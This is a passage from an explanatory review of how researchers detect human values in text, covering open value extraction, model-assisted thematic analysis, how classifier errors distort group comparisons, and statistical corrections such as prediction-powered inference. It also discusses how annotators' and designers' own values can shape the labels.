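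For users, the prompt asked only for values they had stated explicitly. In the researchers' example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says the reunion should strengthen family bonds. The model should name "family bonds", but should not infer a concern for poorer relatives from a remark about prices. The extraction produced 2,483 different names for users' values and 3,307 for the assistant's.

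The researchers grouped only the assistant's values, but the procedure would work on any set of names. It converts the names to embeddings, groups nearby ones, uses a model to propose broader categories, and assigns each name to one of them. The model then renames each category to fit its contents, and the process repeats with the categories. This reduced 3,307 names to 266 groups, then 26, then 5.

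The researchers had chosen the number of levels and the number of top categories in advance, so the total of five top categories is not a finding. The algorithm is designed to shrink each level by the same factor, here the cube root of 3,307/5, or about 8.7. This would give about 380 and 44 groups at the middle levels. The actual figures are lower, presumably because duplicates were removed. People also reviewed every group and rewrote names and descriptions they considered unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

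Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the values named for users in 93.8% of cases and those named for the assistant in 98.8%. The reviewers were told to think of values they would have named, then check that the model's answer covered them and that its reasoning made sense. This tests whether the named values are plausible, not whether people working independently would have chosen them. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers, and the percentages don't cover how the values were grouped.

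The prompt's definition of values greatly affected how often the model found them. The model found explicitly stated values in 45% of users' conversations. When another prompt asked how the assistant responded to values that users expressed or strongly implied, the model found such values in 64% of the same sample.

Open naming also produces labels that few psychologists would call values. The most common labels for users' values were "authenticity", "efficiency" and "clarity". Conversations labelled "authenticity" were most often about writing marketing content, fiction, or material for advancing a career, so many users may only have wanted text that sounded authentic. In a published example from another dataset, someone asks for shorter product titles for a website, and the model names clarity, conciseness and efficiency. These are preferences about product titles, and nothing in the request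 suggests that they guide the person's other choices.

The method also has trouble with rare values, which are a main reason to work without a list. To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed value names that came from only one or a few conversations.

### Which themes do models find and miss?

Researchers have tested language models more often on inductive thematic analysis, in which the model codes interviews and then groups the codes into themes. A theme need not be a value, but finding either involves the same steps. *Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (2025) surveys 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis. It counts 36 that worked inductively and finds no generally accepted way to judge the results.

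Models often do well at naming. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, used several models to analyse 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being. Four experts compared the models' codes with those of human researchers, without knowing who had made them, and preferred the models' codes 61% of the time. The experts also found that the models split the material unnecessarily, missed underlying meanings and sometimes produced themes with unclear boundaries.

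The prompt may explain some of the missed meanings, since it asked for "semantic" coding, which stays close to what people explicitly say. Human codes also influenced the models' codes, because the researchers tested eight versions of the prompt against codes that people had already made for these interviews.

Grouping ideas seems harder for models than naming them. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human-robot interaction, the model's codes were more similar to human analysts' codes than its themes and subthemes were to theirs. Similarity was also lower for abstract and socially situated concepts, which include most values. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model made fewer and larger themes than a human analyst. Such a model might group duty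 and affection under "family", losing the distinction even if it had first named both correctly.

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) shows that a model can miss themes that people find. Human researchers found nine themes, while GPT-4o found six without a knowledge base and six with one. A third of the human themes appeared in neither set. The knowledge base made little difference, since every theme found without it matched at least one found with it. The human researchers put more weight on emotional distress and personal context, and GPT-4o put more on systems, procedures and ethical considerations. A second human team might also have missed some of the nine themes, so GPT-4o's omissions are not necessarily errors. But for a study of values, personal context may be where speakers explain why something matters to them.

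There is less direct evidence on how themes change between runs and between models. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with human labels ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 over ten runs, even with a preset codebook. Without a codebook, there is more room for variation because the model also chooses the categories.

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) proposes running each of three models six times and keeping the themes that appear in at least half of a model's runs. This filters out accidental themes, but it can also remove subtle ones. If a theme has a one-in-three chance of appearing in each run, it has only a 32% chance of appearing in at least three of six. Researchers looking for unexpected values should read the rejected themes too.

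### Whose words end up on the list?

Researchers can test whether an open list of values is independent of its designers' vocabulary by comparing its names with the instructions, existing taxonomies and the original texts. Two of Boyd and colleagues' 16 themes look doubtful on this test. The theme "principles" contains the words "guide", "principle" and "central", and "decision making" contains "make", "decision" and "difficult". The instructions had asked people to write about their "central" values and the "guiding principles" they use to "make difficult decisions", so some participants were probably repeating that wording.

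The Axies lists do better, with values such as "energy independence" and "regional benefits" that are far from Schwartz's terms and clearly belong to the energy debate. But all six annotators did research related to values, and one of their Covid-19 lists includes "conformity", the name of one of Schwartz's ten values. They may have found it in the opinions or recognised it because they already knew the category.

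Without a preset list, a model still describes values in its own vocabulary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English labels may not represent other cultures' perspectives well, and that Claude may be predisposed to find the values its developers trained it on. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), a study of education in Ghana, researchers repeatedly corrected a model's overly literal readings of statements. They also replaced its neutral wording with terms that reflected the strain of the work and institutional conditions. Codes that used the participants' exact words needed less correction.

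Using the speakers' own words is the best protection when naming codes, but it only postpones the problem. "Someone has to be around" can serve as a code for one woman's answer. To count how many people gave a similar reason, the researcher needs a broader name, which the speakers won't have supplied.

### What openness costs

A list made for one set of texts is hard to compare with any other. In the energy study, one group's "fairness" covered opinions that the other group divided between "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". If two towns each made their own list, one might report fairness as the most common value and the other might not mention it, even if their residents had written the same things. Schwartz's list avoids this problem. It also comes with predictions about which values conflict, and a new list has no such predictions until someone tests it.

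Researchers can match an open list to Schwartz's afterwards, but the matches are rarely one to one. Liscio and colleagues found that universalism corresponded to several values in each energy list, while conformity had no counterpart in one of them. A fixed list would have hidden the differences within universalism, but researchers using the open list without conformity would have no figure for that value to compare with other studies.

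Whether to use a preset list depends on the study's purpose. To compare countries or decades, researchers need the same categories throughout, even if they lose some detail. A municipality that wants to know why residents oppose an energy plan learns more from a label like "landscape preservation" than from "universalism", and may never need to compare its results with another town's.

Many projects could combine the two approaches. Researchers would identify values in a sample without a preset list, settle on a list, and then apply it to all the texts by deductive coding. They would need to draw the sample from every group they want to compare, since a list based on one town's interviews could miss what matters in another. They should also let coders record values that don't fit the list under "other". But these entries can improve the list only if the people in charge are willing to change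 it, as illustrated by the 2022 argument dataset, for which most suggestions went unused.

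## How do labelling errors change what a study concludes?

Researchers usually label texts to compare groups, for instance to see whether one party appeals to security more than another. A classifier with a good average score can still produce a false finding if it makes more errors on one group's texts than on the other's.

### A difference that does not exist

Suppose 10% of the texts from each of two groups, A and B, express security. A classifier correctly flags 60% of these texts in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other texts in A and 10% in B, perhaps because people in B write more about the police without appealing to security.

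In group A, the classifier correctly flags 6% of all texts (60% of the 10% that appeal to security) and wrongly flags 4.5% (5% of the other 90%), so the measured rate is 10.5%. In group B, it also correctly flags 6% but wrongly flags 9% (10% of the other 90%), so the measured rate is 15%. A researcher would report that B appeals to security over 40% more often than A, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

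Researchers can't detect this from the overall scores. If the groups are the same size, the classifier labels about 89% of the texts correctly and has an F1 of 0.53 for security, not far below the macro F1 that won the 2023 competition. Collecting more texts makes the problem worse. With 100 texts per group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 per group it has a p-value of about 0.003, so the false finding looks well supported.

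The measured rate m depends on the true rate p, the share s of true cases that the classifier finds, and the share f of other texts that it wrongly flags:

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

The true rate is (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10 for A and (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10 for B.

The correction works only if the researcher knows s and f for each group. Using the average false-alarm rate of 7.5% for both groups would give 5.7% for A and 14.3% for B, which nearly doubles the false difference. The error rates must also come from texts like the ones in the study, so a classifier's published scores on debate arguments don't help correct results from interviews. If s and f are close, small errors in estimating them cause large errors in p, and if they are equal, the labels contain no information about p.

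If a classifier has the same error rates in two groups, its errors do not create a difference between them, but they shrink a real one. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of texts expressing a value that the classifier detects and f is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. If s is 60% and f is 5%, true rates of 10% and 20% appear as 10.5% and 16%, and a small study could miss the difference.

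A classifier's error rates can differ between groups even if it treats each kind of sentence the same way in every group. For example, language models often label universalism as benevolence, so a group that appeals more to universalism will also seem to appeal more to benevolence.

### Refugees' hopes for their children

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found errors of this kind in real interviews. They used 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees and Bangladeshi residents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them.

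Some of the 19 codes are close to values. "Aspiration" covers intangible goals, such as a child living with dignity or being a good human being, and has religious and secular versions. "Ambition" covers concrete goals, such as becoming a doctor or reaching a certain level of education. Other codes describe parents' ability to help, such as their budget or their knowledge of the steps involved.

GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls ChatGPT) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 coded machine translations of the interviews. For each code, the prompt gave detailed instructions and four worked examples. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' codes. On 200 interviews kept for testing, the average F1 was 0.54 for these classifiers, 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.30 for both versions of Llama 2.

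All three language models assigned most codes too often, and overused some codes much more than others. In the sociologists' coding, the parents' secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as their religious ones, but in ChatGPT's coding they were about three times as common. Someone relying on ChatGPT would have concluded that the parents' aspirations were far more secular than the sociologists had found.

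Ashwin and colleagues tested whether labelling errors could be predicted from the speakers' characteristics, including refugee status, the parent's sex and education, the child's sex, household income and experience of trauma. These characteristics predicted the language models' errors for many of the codes, but the trained classifiers' errors for only one of 19, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

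This test can also give a positive result when error rates are equal, which is a less serious problem. A classifier that misses 40% of true cases in every group misses more cases in the group where the code is more common, so refugee status would predict its errors whenever refugees and hosts really differed. But equal error rates would shrink a difference without reversing it, so they can't explain all the results. Based on ChatGPT's codes, parents were significantly more likely to have low educational ambitions for a son than for a daughter. The sociologists' codes showed no significant difference, and the trained classifiers, applied to more interviews, gave a marginally significant result in the opposite direction.

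The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models absorbed preconceptions from training data in which people like these are poorly represented. The comparison also favours the trained classifiers, which had learned from the same sociologists' codes. The models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors of this kind, although a peer-reviewed version by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), which lists Llama 3 among its keywords, reaches the same general conclusion. Researchers can find out only by comparing a model's errors across the groups in their own study, which requires some human labels from each group.

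### How the choice of model can decide the result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, news articles, tweets and open survey answers. For these tasks, they wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones.

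The researchers tested each hypothesis first with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using five to seven prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. They then averaged the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. The average was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with an expected 53% for random labels.

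The table shows how often GPT-4o's labels led to each kind of wrong conclusion, and how often the labels from at least one choice of model and prompt did. The first row is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no difference, and the other rows are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed one.

| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o, average | Possible with any of the 18 models | Possible with the seven best models |
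|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that is not there | 26% | 94% | 70% |
| Missing a real difference | 32% | 98% | 68% |
| Reversing a real difference | 4% | 68% | – |

Researchers who wanted a particular result could therefore usually get it by trying different models and prompts and reporting only the one that worked. The 94% figure is high because one wrong result among roughly 100 combinations is enough to count, and some of those combinations use very weak models. The 26% figure is more troubling for honest researchers who choose one good model and never look for a better result, because the usual significance threshold is meant to keep such false findings to 5%.

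High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues weight F1 by how common each label is, which can hide errors on rare labels. The models' conclusions were also no more reliable on tasks where human annotators agreed closely.

The clearest warning sign was a p-value near 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. Whether a prompt was detailed or contained examples explained very little of the variation in errors. Rewording a prompt can still change a result, because two equally detailed prompts can produce different labels.

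Some of these errors would occur without language models. If a difference is barely significant with one set of human labels, a second set could easily make it non-significant. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for this uncertainty. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their results don't show how the models would do on the ambiguous texts common in values research. They tested models from the GPT-4o generation, and the benefit of size was already levelling off, as going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate only from 37% to 32%.

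Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting the results for every combination tried. These steps make it harder to pick a convenient result, but they can't remove an error that all the models share.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimates the classifier's overall error directly. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher compares their labels with the machine's labels for the same sample:

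corrected rate = machine rate in all texts − (machine rate in sample − human rate in sample)

Suppose group B has 50,000 texts, and the classifier flags 15% of them for security. In a random sample of 400, it flags 64 texts (16%), while people find security in 44 (11%). The classifier overcounts by 5 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected rate for the full collection is 15% − 5% = 10%. The human labels alone would have given 11%. The machine labels improve the estimate because they show that the sample has a slightly higher share of flagged texts than the full collection.

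The method gives a valid confidence interval however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier makes the interval wider. With n human-labelled texts and N machine-labelled ones, the 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

Here V₁ is the variance of the difference between the machine and human labels, and V₂ is the variance of the machine labels. N is usually so large that only V₁/n matters. For an estimate that uses only the human labels, the corresponding term is their variance divided by n. For group B, V₁ is about 0.13 and the variance of the human labels is 0.09, so the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

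*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels an adjustable weight, which can fall to zero if those labels are useless. For group B, the best weight is about 0.35. The paper describes the result as "essentially never worse" than using either the human labels alone or the original method.

Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to regressions, such as one that relates security to a writer's age, education and party. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed why this is needed with a simulation in which the machine labels were 90% accurate. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time. Their method works as follows:

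1. The researcher draws a random sample of texts for experts to label, with a known probability π of choosing each text.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the expert's label from the machine's label and other information about the text. It never uses a text's own expert label to make a prediction for that text.
3. Each text receives a corrected value. If no expert labelled it, this is simply the prediction g. If an expert gave it the label Y, the value is g + (Y − g)/π.
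4. The researcher uses the corrected values in the regression in place of labels.

Suppose experts label 100 of 10,000 texts, so π is 0.01, and the prediction for one of these texts is 0.3. If the expert finds security in the text, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3. If not, the corrected value is 0.3 − 0.3/0.01 = −29.7. These values make no sense as labels for a single text, but each expert-labelled text represents 100 texts, and the errors cancel on average.

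As in an audit, the sample must be random and include texts that the model did not flag. Design-based supervised learning allows some texts to have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows each text's probability of selection, π, and none is zero. For a rare value, experts could label 10% of the flagged texts and 1% of the rest, and dividing by π would adjust for the different rates.

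Researchers also can't use the same human labels both to refine a prompt and to correct for the model's errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method's validity depends on making the predictions independently of the data used for the correction. A researcher who has revised a prompt until it matched 400 human labels therefore needs new labels for the correction, since the model will make unusually few errors on the old ones.

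### How many human labels does a correction need?

The number of human-labelled texts a study needs depends on what it is trying to show. If 10% of texts express a value, a sample of 100 will contain only about ten that do, and the human labels alone would give an estimate of that rate to within about 6 percentage points either way. This may be enough to show that the value is uncommon, but not whether one group expresses it slightly more than another.

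The table shows how many human labels per group a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The numbers come from applying the standard sample-size formula to the classifier from the worked example. The last column uses the adjustable weight and assumes an unlimited number of machine-labelled texts.

| True rates in A and B | Human labels alone | Human labels with corrected machine labels |
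|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 140 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 510 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,830 | 2,920 |

Accuracy still matters after correction because it determines how much human labelling the classifier saves. A classifier with an F1 near 0.5 saves only about a quarter of it, however many texts it processes. With a classifier that found 90% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the study in the second row would need about 130 human labels per group instead of 680.

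Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections with between 25 and 1,000 human labels. When they added human labels to the machine labels without a correction, they found a difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference, a related correction in which people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, reduced this rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

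But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of machine labels as certain, so it finds many differences, both true and false. The correction accounts for the fact that only 100 labels are trustworthy, which is often too few to establish a difference.

Using 1,000 human labels alone gave fewer wrong conclusions on average (about 20%) than any method that used language models. In theory, a well-weighted correction should do at least as well when samples are large. With few labels, the weight is uncertain, which may explain some of the gap. A team that can collect 1,000 human labels should therefore analyse them on their own first, then check whether adding machine labels narrows the interval.

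### Correcting towards the human labels

These methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 10% of each group's texts appeal to security, but the coders share a background with group A and recognise 90% of its appeals, compared with only 60% of group B's, which use unfamiliar expressions. If they make no false alarms, they will find security in 9% of A's texts and 6% of B's. A correction will move the machine's estimates of 10.5% for A and 15% for B towards these figures, again producing a false difference between the groups. More labels from the same coders would only narrow the intervals around the wrong figures.

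This bias is hard to notice because the coders may agree closely with one another. In the study by Liu and colleagues, they did so on several codes where a blinded expert preferred the models' coding. Egami and colleagues call the expert labels "gold-standard", and Baumann and colleagues treat theirs as error-free for their analysis. That assumption is easier to accept when the labels record whether a tweet mentions a topic than when they record whether it expresses humility.

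Researchers can test how much a finding depends on the coders by having two groups with different backgrounds label the same random sample, then running the correction separately with each set of labels. If B appeals to security more than A with only one of the two sets, the finding depends on who labelled the texts, and the study should report both results.

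## Does automation remove the designers' own values or hide them?

A finding can be affected by the values of the coders and of the people who chose the list of values, collected the texts, worded the instructions and decided what would count as a good score. Automation removes people from some of these steps, but they still control the rest.

### Eight places where values can enter

| Step | What somebody decides | What automation does to that influence |
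|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Which values a label may name | Leaves a preset list unchanged; open extraction moves the choice to the prompt and the model's vocabulary |
| Choice of texts | Which texts are worth labelling | Leaves it unchanged, or moves it to a model that filters the texts |
| Definitions | What each value includes | Leaves it with the researchers, but moves whatever they left unsaid to the model |
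| Annotators | How to read a particular text | Moves their readings into a trained classifier; zero-shot labelling removes them |
| Aggregation | Whose reading wins when readers differ | Moves it to the training data; with one zero-shot model there is nothing to aggregate |
| Model | Which system does the reading | Adds an influence that hand-coding did not have |
| Threshold | How strong a hint has to be | Moves it from each reader's judgement to a number |
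| Test of success | What counts as a correct label | Leaves it unchanged |

Designers still influence the results of automated detection, most clearly through the taxonomy. Systems in the 2023 competition could find appeals to objectivity only because the organisers had added that category to Schwartz's list.

The choice of texts gets less attention, although a model may now make it. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o score 142,652 public posts for comprehensibility before anyone rated them, and dropped the 37% below the top score. The prompt favoured well-structured posts that need little outside context. On a balanced sample, this filter kept only about 70% of the posts that at least two of three researchers had found comprehensible. It probably dropped posts full of slang or running jokes more often than others, and whatever values they expressed were lost too. Later accuracy scores can't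 measure this loss, because the discarded posts are also missing from the test set.

Seemingly technical choices in how values are defined can affect which values are found in a text. For the rough sorting of the posts, GPT-4o was instructed to count a value as reflected whether a post supported or opposed it, so a post mocking tradition could score high for tradition. *Value Faces* (2026), which labels people's chat logs with Schwartz's values, has a separate low rating for acting against a value, so the same post would score low there. Epstein and colleagues also renamed some values to help raters understand them, and several of their calibration questions use "equality", "reputation" or "wealth" instead of universal concern, face or resources. A reader might well find equality in a post without thinking of universal concern.

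A threshold is at least visible, and anyone can change it. In their matched experiment, Yeste and Rosso used a single threshold of 0.18 for all 19 values and found that the best alternative would have raised macro-F1 on the validation sentences by only 0.0007. The choice is therefore harmless for comparing systems. It may still affect counts of values, because a lower threshold adds labels even when the gain in recall and the loss in precision leave F1 unchanged.

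### Do readers see their own values?

Annotator projection is the only influence in the table that researchers have measured directly in value labelling. For each of the 19 values, Epstein and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts people's ratings of posts from their own values and from characteristics such as age and party. Holding a value predicted seeing it in posts for eight of the values: dominance, resources, achievement, self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, personal security and societal security.

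If there were no real associations, about one of the 19 tests would be significant at the usual 5% threshold, so eight significant results are unlikely to be luck. The survey also assigned posts at random, which rules out the possibility that ambitious raters received more posts about success.

But the regression does not show that these raters were wrong. People who care about security may imagine appeals to it, or they may notice real ones that others miss. Both would produce the same result, and to tell them apart, researchers would need posts whose values they know from another source, such as the writers. The result could also come from how people use rating scales, since someone who gives high scores to everything will appear both to hold a value and to see it. But that habit should affect all the values, and 11 of the 19 showed no detectable association.

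Seven of the eight values on the list concern a person's own success, freedom or safety, and none belongs to benevolence or universalism. Readers disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability, but holding the value didn't predict seeing it for any of these three. So this simple kind of projection doesn't seem to explain the largest disagreements. However, most people say they care about those close to them, so their answers vary little and the regression could miss an effect. And with more than 32,000 ratings of posts, even a weak association can be statistically significant.

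Republicans were also more likely than other raters to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, nature and both kinds of self-direction in a given post. Modeling each rater individually improved predictions more for Republicans and for men, which suggests that the consensus model had fit their ratings less well.

When a classifier learns from average ratings, readers' projection of their own values onto the text cancels out only if the panel is balanced. If readers who prize achievement rate a post 3 out of 6 for achievement and other readers rate it 1, an evenly split panel averages 2, but a panel in which three quarters prize achievement averages 2.5. The classifier will reproduce the average it learned from in every collection it labels afterwards.

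### Do a model's leanings affect its labels?

Language models' answers favour some values over others fairly consistently, whatever it means for a model to have values. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that in studies based on Schwartz's theory, models tend towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and away from power and achievement. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports a partly different order, with benevolence, security and self-direction ranked highest. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, relative to people, most models value care and fairness more strongly than authority, loyalty and sanctity, and that models from different companies differ systematically.

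These findings show which values models favour, but not whether this affects the values they detect in other people's writing. Researchers would need to adapt Epstein and colleagues' regression, with models in place of raters, to test for a link. They would use one set of questions to measure which values each model favours, then test whether the models that favour a value also assign it too often. Direct tests of this kind are hard to find.

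*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* allows a check for projection, because each of the ten values was the correct label for 10% of the texts. If the 20 models had projected the leanings in the review, they would have overused universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and underused power and achievement. They did overuse benevolence, which received about 12% of the labels, but universalism received only 5.8%. Power and achievement together received 19.8%, almost exactly their real share, and so did security and conformity. The models also mislabelled security as power about four times as often as their general labelling habits would predict. Confusion between neighbouring values explains this better than projection does. The check is crude, because the leanings come from studies of other models and the totals may hide individual models that do project.

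Leanings can also enter before labelling starts, if a model summarises or rewrites the texts. Epstein and colleagues describe a study in which Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) had language models rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human annotators found that the rewrites put less emphasis on conservation values and more on benevolence and universalism. Researchers who use a model to shorten interviews before coding them could introduce the same shift, and human coders would not notice it if they saw only the summaries.

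*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares how people and models label the political ideology of news articles. Among the articles about elections, a machine method linked sentiment towards a topic with ideology, but the human labels showed no such effect. The paper attributes this to zero-shot models relying on surface cues that happen to correlate with ideology. Fine-tuning on human labels brought the models closer to the human pattern. This is an improvement if the human labels are sound, but fine-tuning would just as readily teach a model the annotators' prejudices.

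The language of a prompt can change the values a model expresses. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three frontier models on personal dilemmas across 10 countries and seven languages. Using the local language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivism and Gemini's towards individualism, and made no real difference to GPT-5.4's. Labelling may not behave like advice, but if it does, researchers would need to test their own model to find the direction of any language effect. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) studied a task closer to detection, asking models to judge the values in 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages, and concluded that their judgement across languages urgently needs to improve. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the instructions were in Russian but the names of the values were in English, so some of the confusions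 may come from how the models connect English value words with Russian sentences.

Researchers can also assign a model a persona by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. When models judged moral dilemmas in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) varied personas by sex and ethnicity and collected 5,750 questionnaire answers from each model. The personas had almost no effect, although the models differed strongly from one another. The two results are compatible, since assigning a political persona practically amounts to telling the model which values to favour. Neither study asked the models to label values in a text.

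Designers also choose how to describe the persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common formats, from "You are a ..." to giving only a name such as Ms. Garcia, and finds that the results vary with the wording. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) adds that an assigned persona is difficult to separate from the tendencies a model already has. Asking a model to label as a conservative would probably change some labels, but the new ones might reflect a stereotype of conservatives rather than the values conservative readers see in the text.

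### What automation does remove

Human coders get tired, and their standards drift. A coder who has read forty interviews about money may begin to treat every mention of pay as an appeal to wealth. A model that receives each text separately applies the same instructions to every text, and earlier texts don't affect how it labels later ones.

Its labels are also fairly repeatable. Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time under identical conditions. Depending on the model, the second run gave exactly the same set of codes for 71% to 99% of the messages, with kappas from 0.87 to nearly 1. The human coders agreed with one another much less, but the comparison is not quite fair because no person coded the same messages twice. Exact repetition is harder to guarantee with a commercial model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* notes that outputs can vary slightly even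 at the least random setting, because providers change their hardware and process requests in batches.

Critics can also inspect the instructions. Yeste and Rosso kept their collection of value definitions and guidelines small so that people could check it by hand, and numbered each version so that others can trace a result to the exact wording. Someone who thinks a guideline favours one political side can point to the specific line. When human coders settle a difficult case in conversation, they may leave no such record.

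*Value Faces* shows how useful this can be. During development, the researchers noticed that Gemma 3, the model they used, often confused the rating for a conversation that did not show a value with the rating for one that showed its opposite. They told the model to use the "opposite" rating only when there was concrete evidence that the writer rejected the value or acted against it. The number of "opposite" ratings on the same 245 conversations fell from 767 to 359. Human coders with the same misunderstanding would have had to code the conversations again by hand.

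Before the correction, the system consistently reported that people opposed values they had merely not mentioned. The researchers found this problem in their own chat logs, where they knew what the writers were like, and judged the new wording partly by how well the results met users' expectations. The correction removed a consistent error, but deciding when the prompt was finished still depended on somebody's view of what the labels should look like.

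### What automation hides

A team that downloads a classifier trained on the 2023 arguments gets a score for each value. The scores do not include the crowdworkers' instructions, such as the question of which values someone "might" appeal to, or show which labels an expert changed. The papers record these choices, but a user does not need to think about them. Researchers who code by hand usually have to choose a codebook, train people to apply it, and reconsider what the codes mean when coders disagree.

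An interpretation of a value has more influence when a single model applies it to every text. Suppose that 66 annotators, the number who labelled the ValuesML texts, share the work equally, and that each tends to overcount or undercount security by about 8 percentage points. If these tendencies are independent, they largely cancel out, and the error in the overall count is typically about 8/√66, or 1 point. A single model with the same tendency would be off by the full 8 points, however many texts it labelled.

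Using several models helps only if their errors differ. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, eight confusions recurred across the models, and six of them remained significant whichever model family the researchers left out. In Liu and colleagues' study, all five models omitted the same 32% of the codes that people had assigned. Researchers also have no reliable rule for predicting whether shared errors will be missed values or extra ones. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models miss much of the moral content in texts despite careful prompting, whereas the prompted model in Yeste and Rosso's study of single sentences assigned too many values.

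The usual test of success makes this worse, because a system scores higher when it copies the annotators. Suppose 20 texts appeal to tradition, five of them by describing family recipes, and the annotators miss those five. A system that finds all 20 has a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, while a system that misses the same five scores 1 on both. In Liu and colleagues' blind test, an expert preferred the models' use of some codes on which people agreed. This suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

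Automation seems more likely to hide designers' projection of their own values than to remove it. Consistency, stamina and repeatability help a system apply its designers' choices faithfully, but the choices are still the designers' own. Inspectable instructions do help expose those choices if someone reads them.

### The argument over lists in value sensitive design

Designers had a similar argument before language models existed. Batya Friedman and others developed value sensitive design, an approach that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Its literature includes lists of values to consider, such as privacy, trust and autonomy.

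One argument for such lists is moral. According to Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, though they can take very different forms across cultures. A designer who waited for users to mention privacy might build a system that ignored it.

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, objected that using a preset list of values imposes those values on whatever case the researchers are studying. They wanted designers to find out first how the people concerned express what matters to them. Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, would keep lists as aids to thinking, but wanted researchers to put them in context and make weaker claims about universal values. They also asked for publications that make the voices of both participants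 and researchers clearer. Shilton, in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviews 30 years of research and counts whose values to consider, and what indicates a value, among the continuing controversies.

The moral argument for lists of values does not justify using a list to label text. Even if everyone ought to respect privacy, that is no evidence that a particular speaker appealed to it. A list used for detection needs another justification, such as allowing researchers to compare countries or decades using the same categories.

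Le Dantec and colleagues' objection becomes more serious with automation. A designer with a list still talks to people and may notice that they keep returning to something that isn't on it, whereas a classifier with 19 outputs can only assign those 19 values. Open extraction would allow new values, but their names would then come from the model. Borning and Muller's request is much easier to satisfy, since researchers can state who chose the list and why, print the full prompt, and quote some of the texts next to their labels.

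### How to test for projection

Automation seems to make it easier to test whether designers have projected their own values onto the text, a view that fits the evidence better than saying it removes or hides those values. A human team could take months to recode a large collection with a different codebook, so few would attempt it, but a model can do it overnight. If changing one choice changes a finding, the finding depends on that choice.

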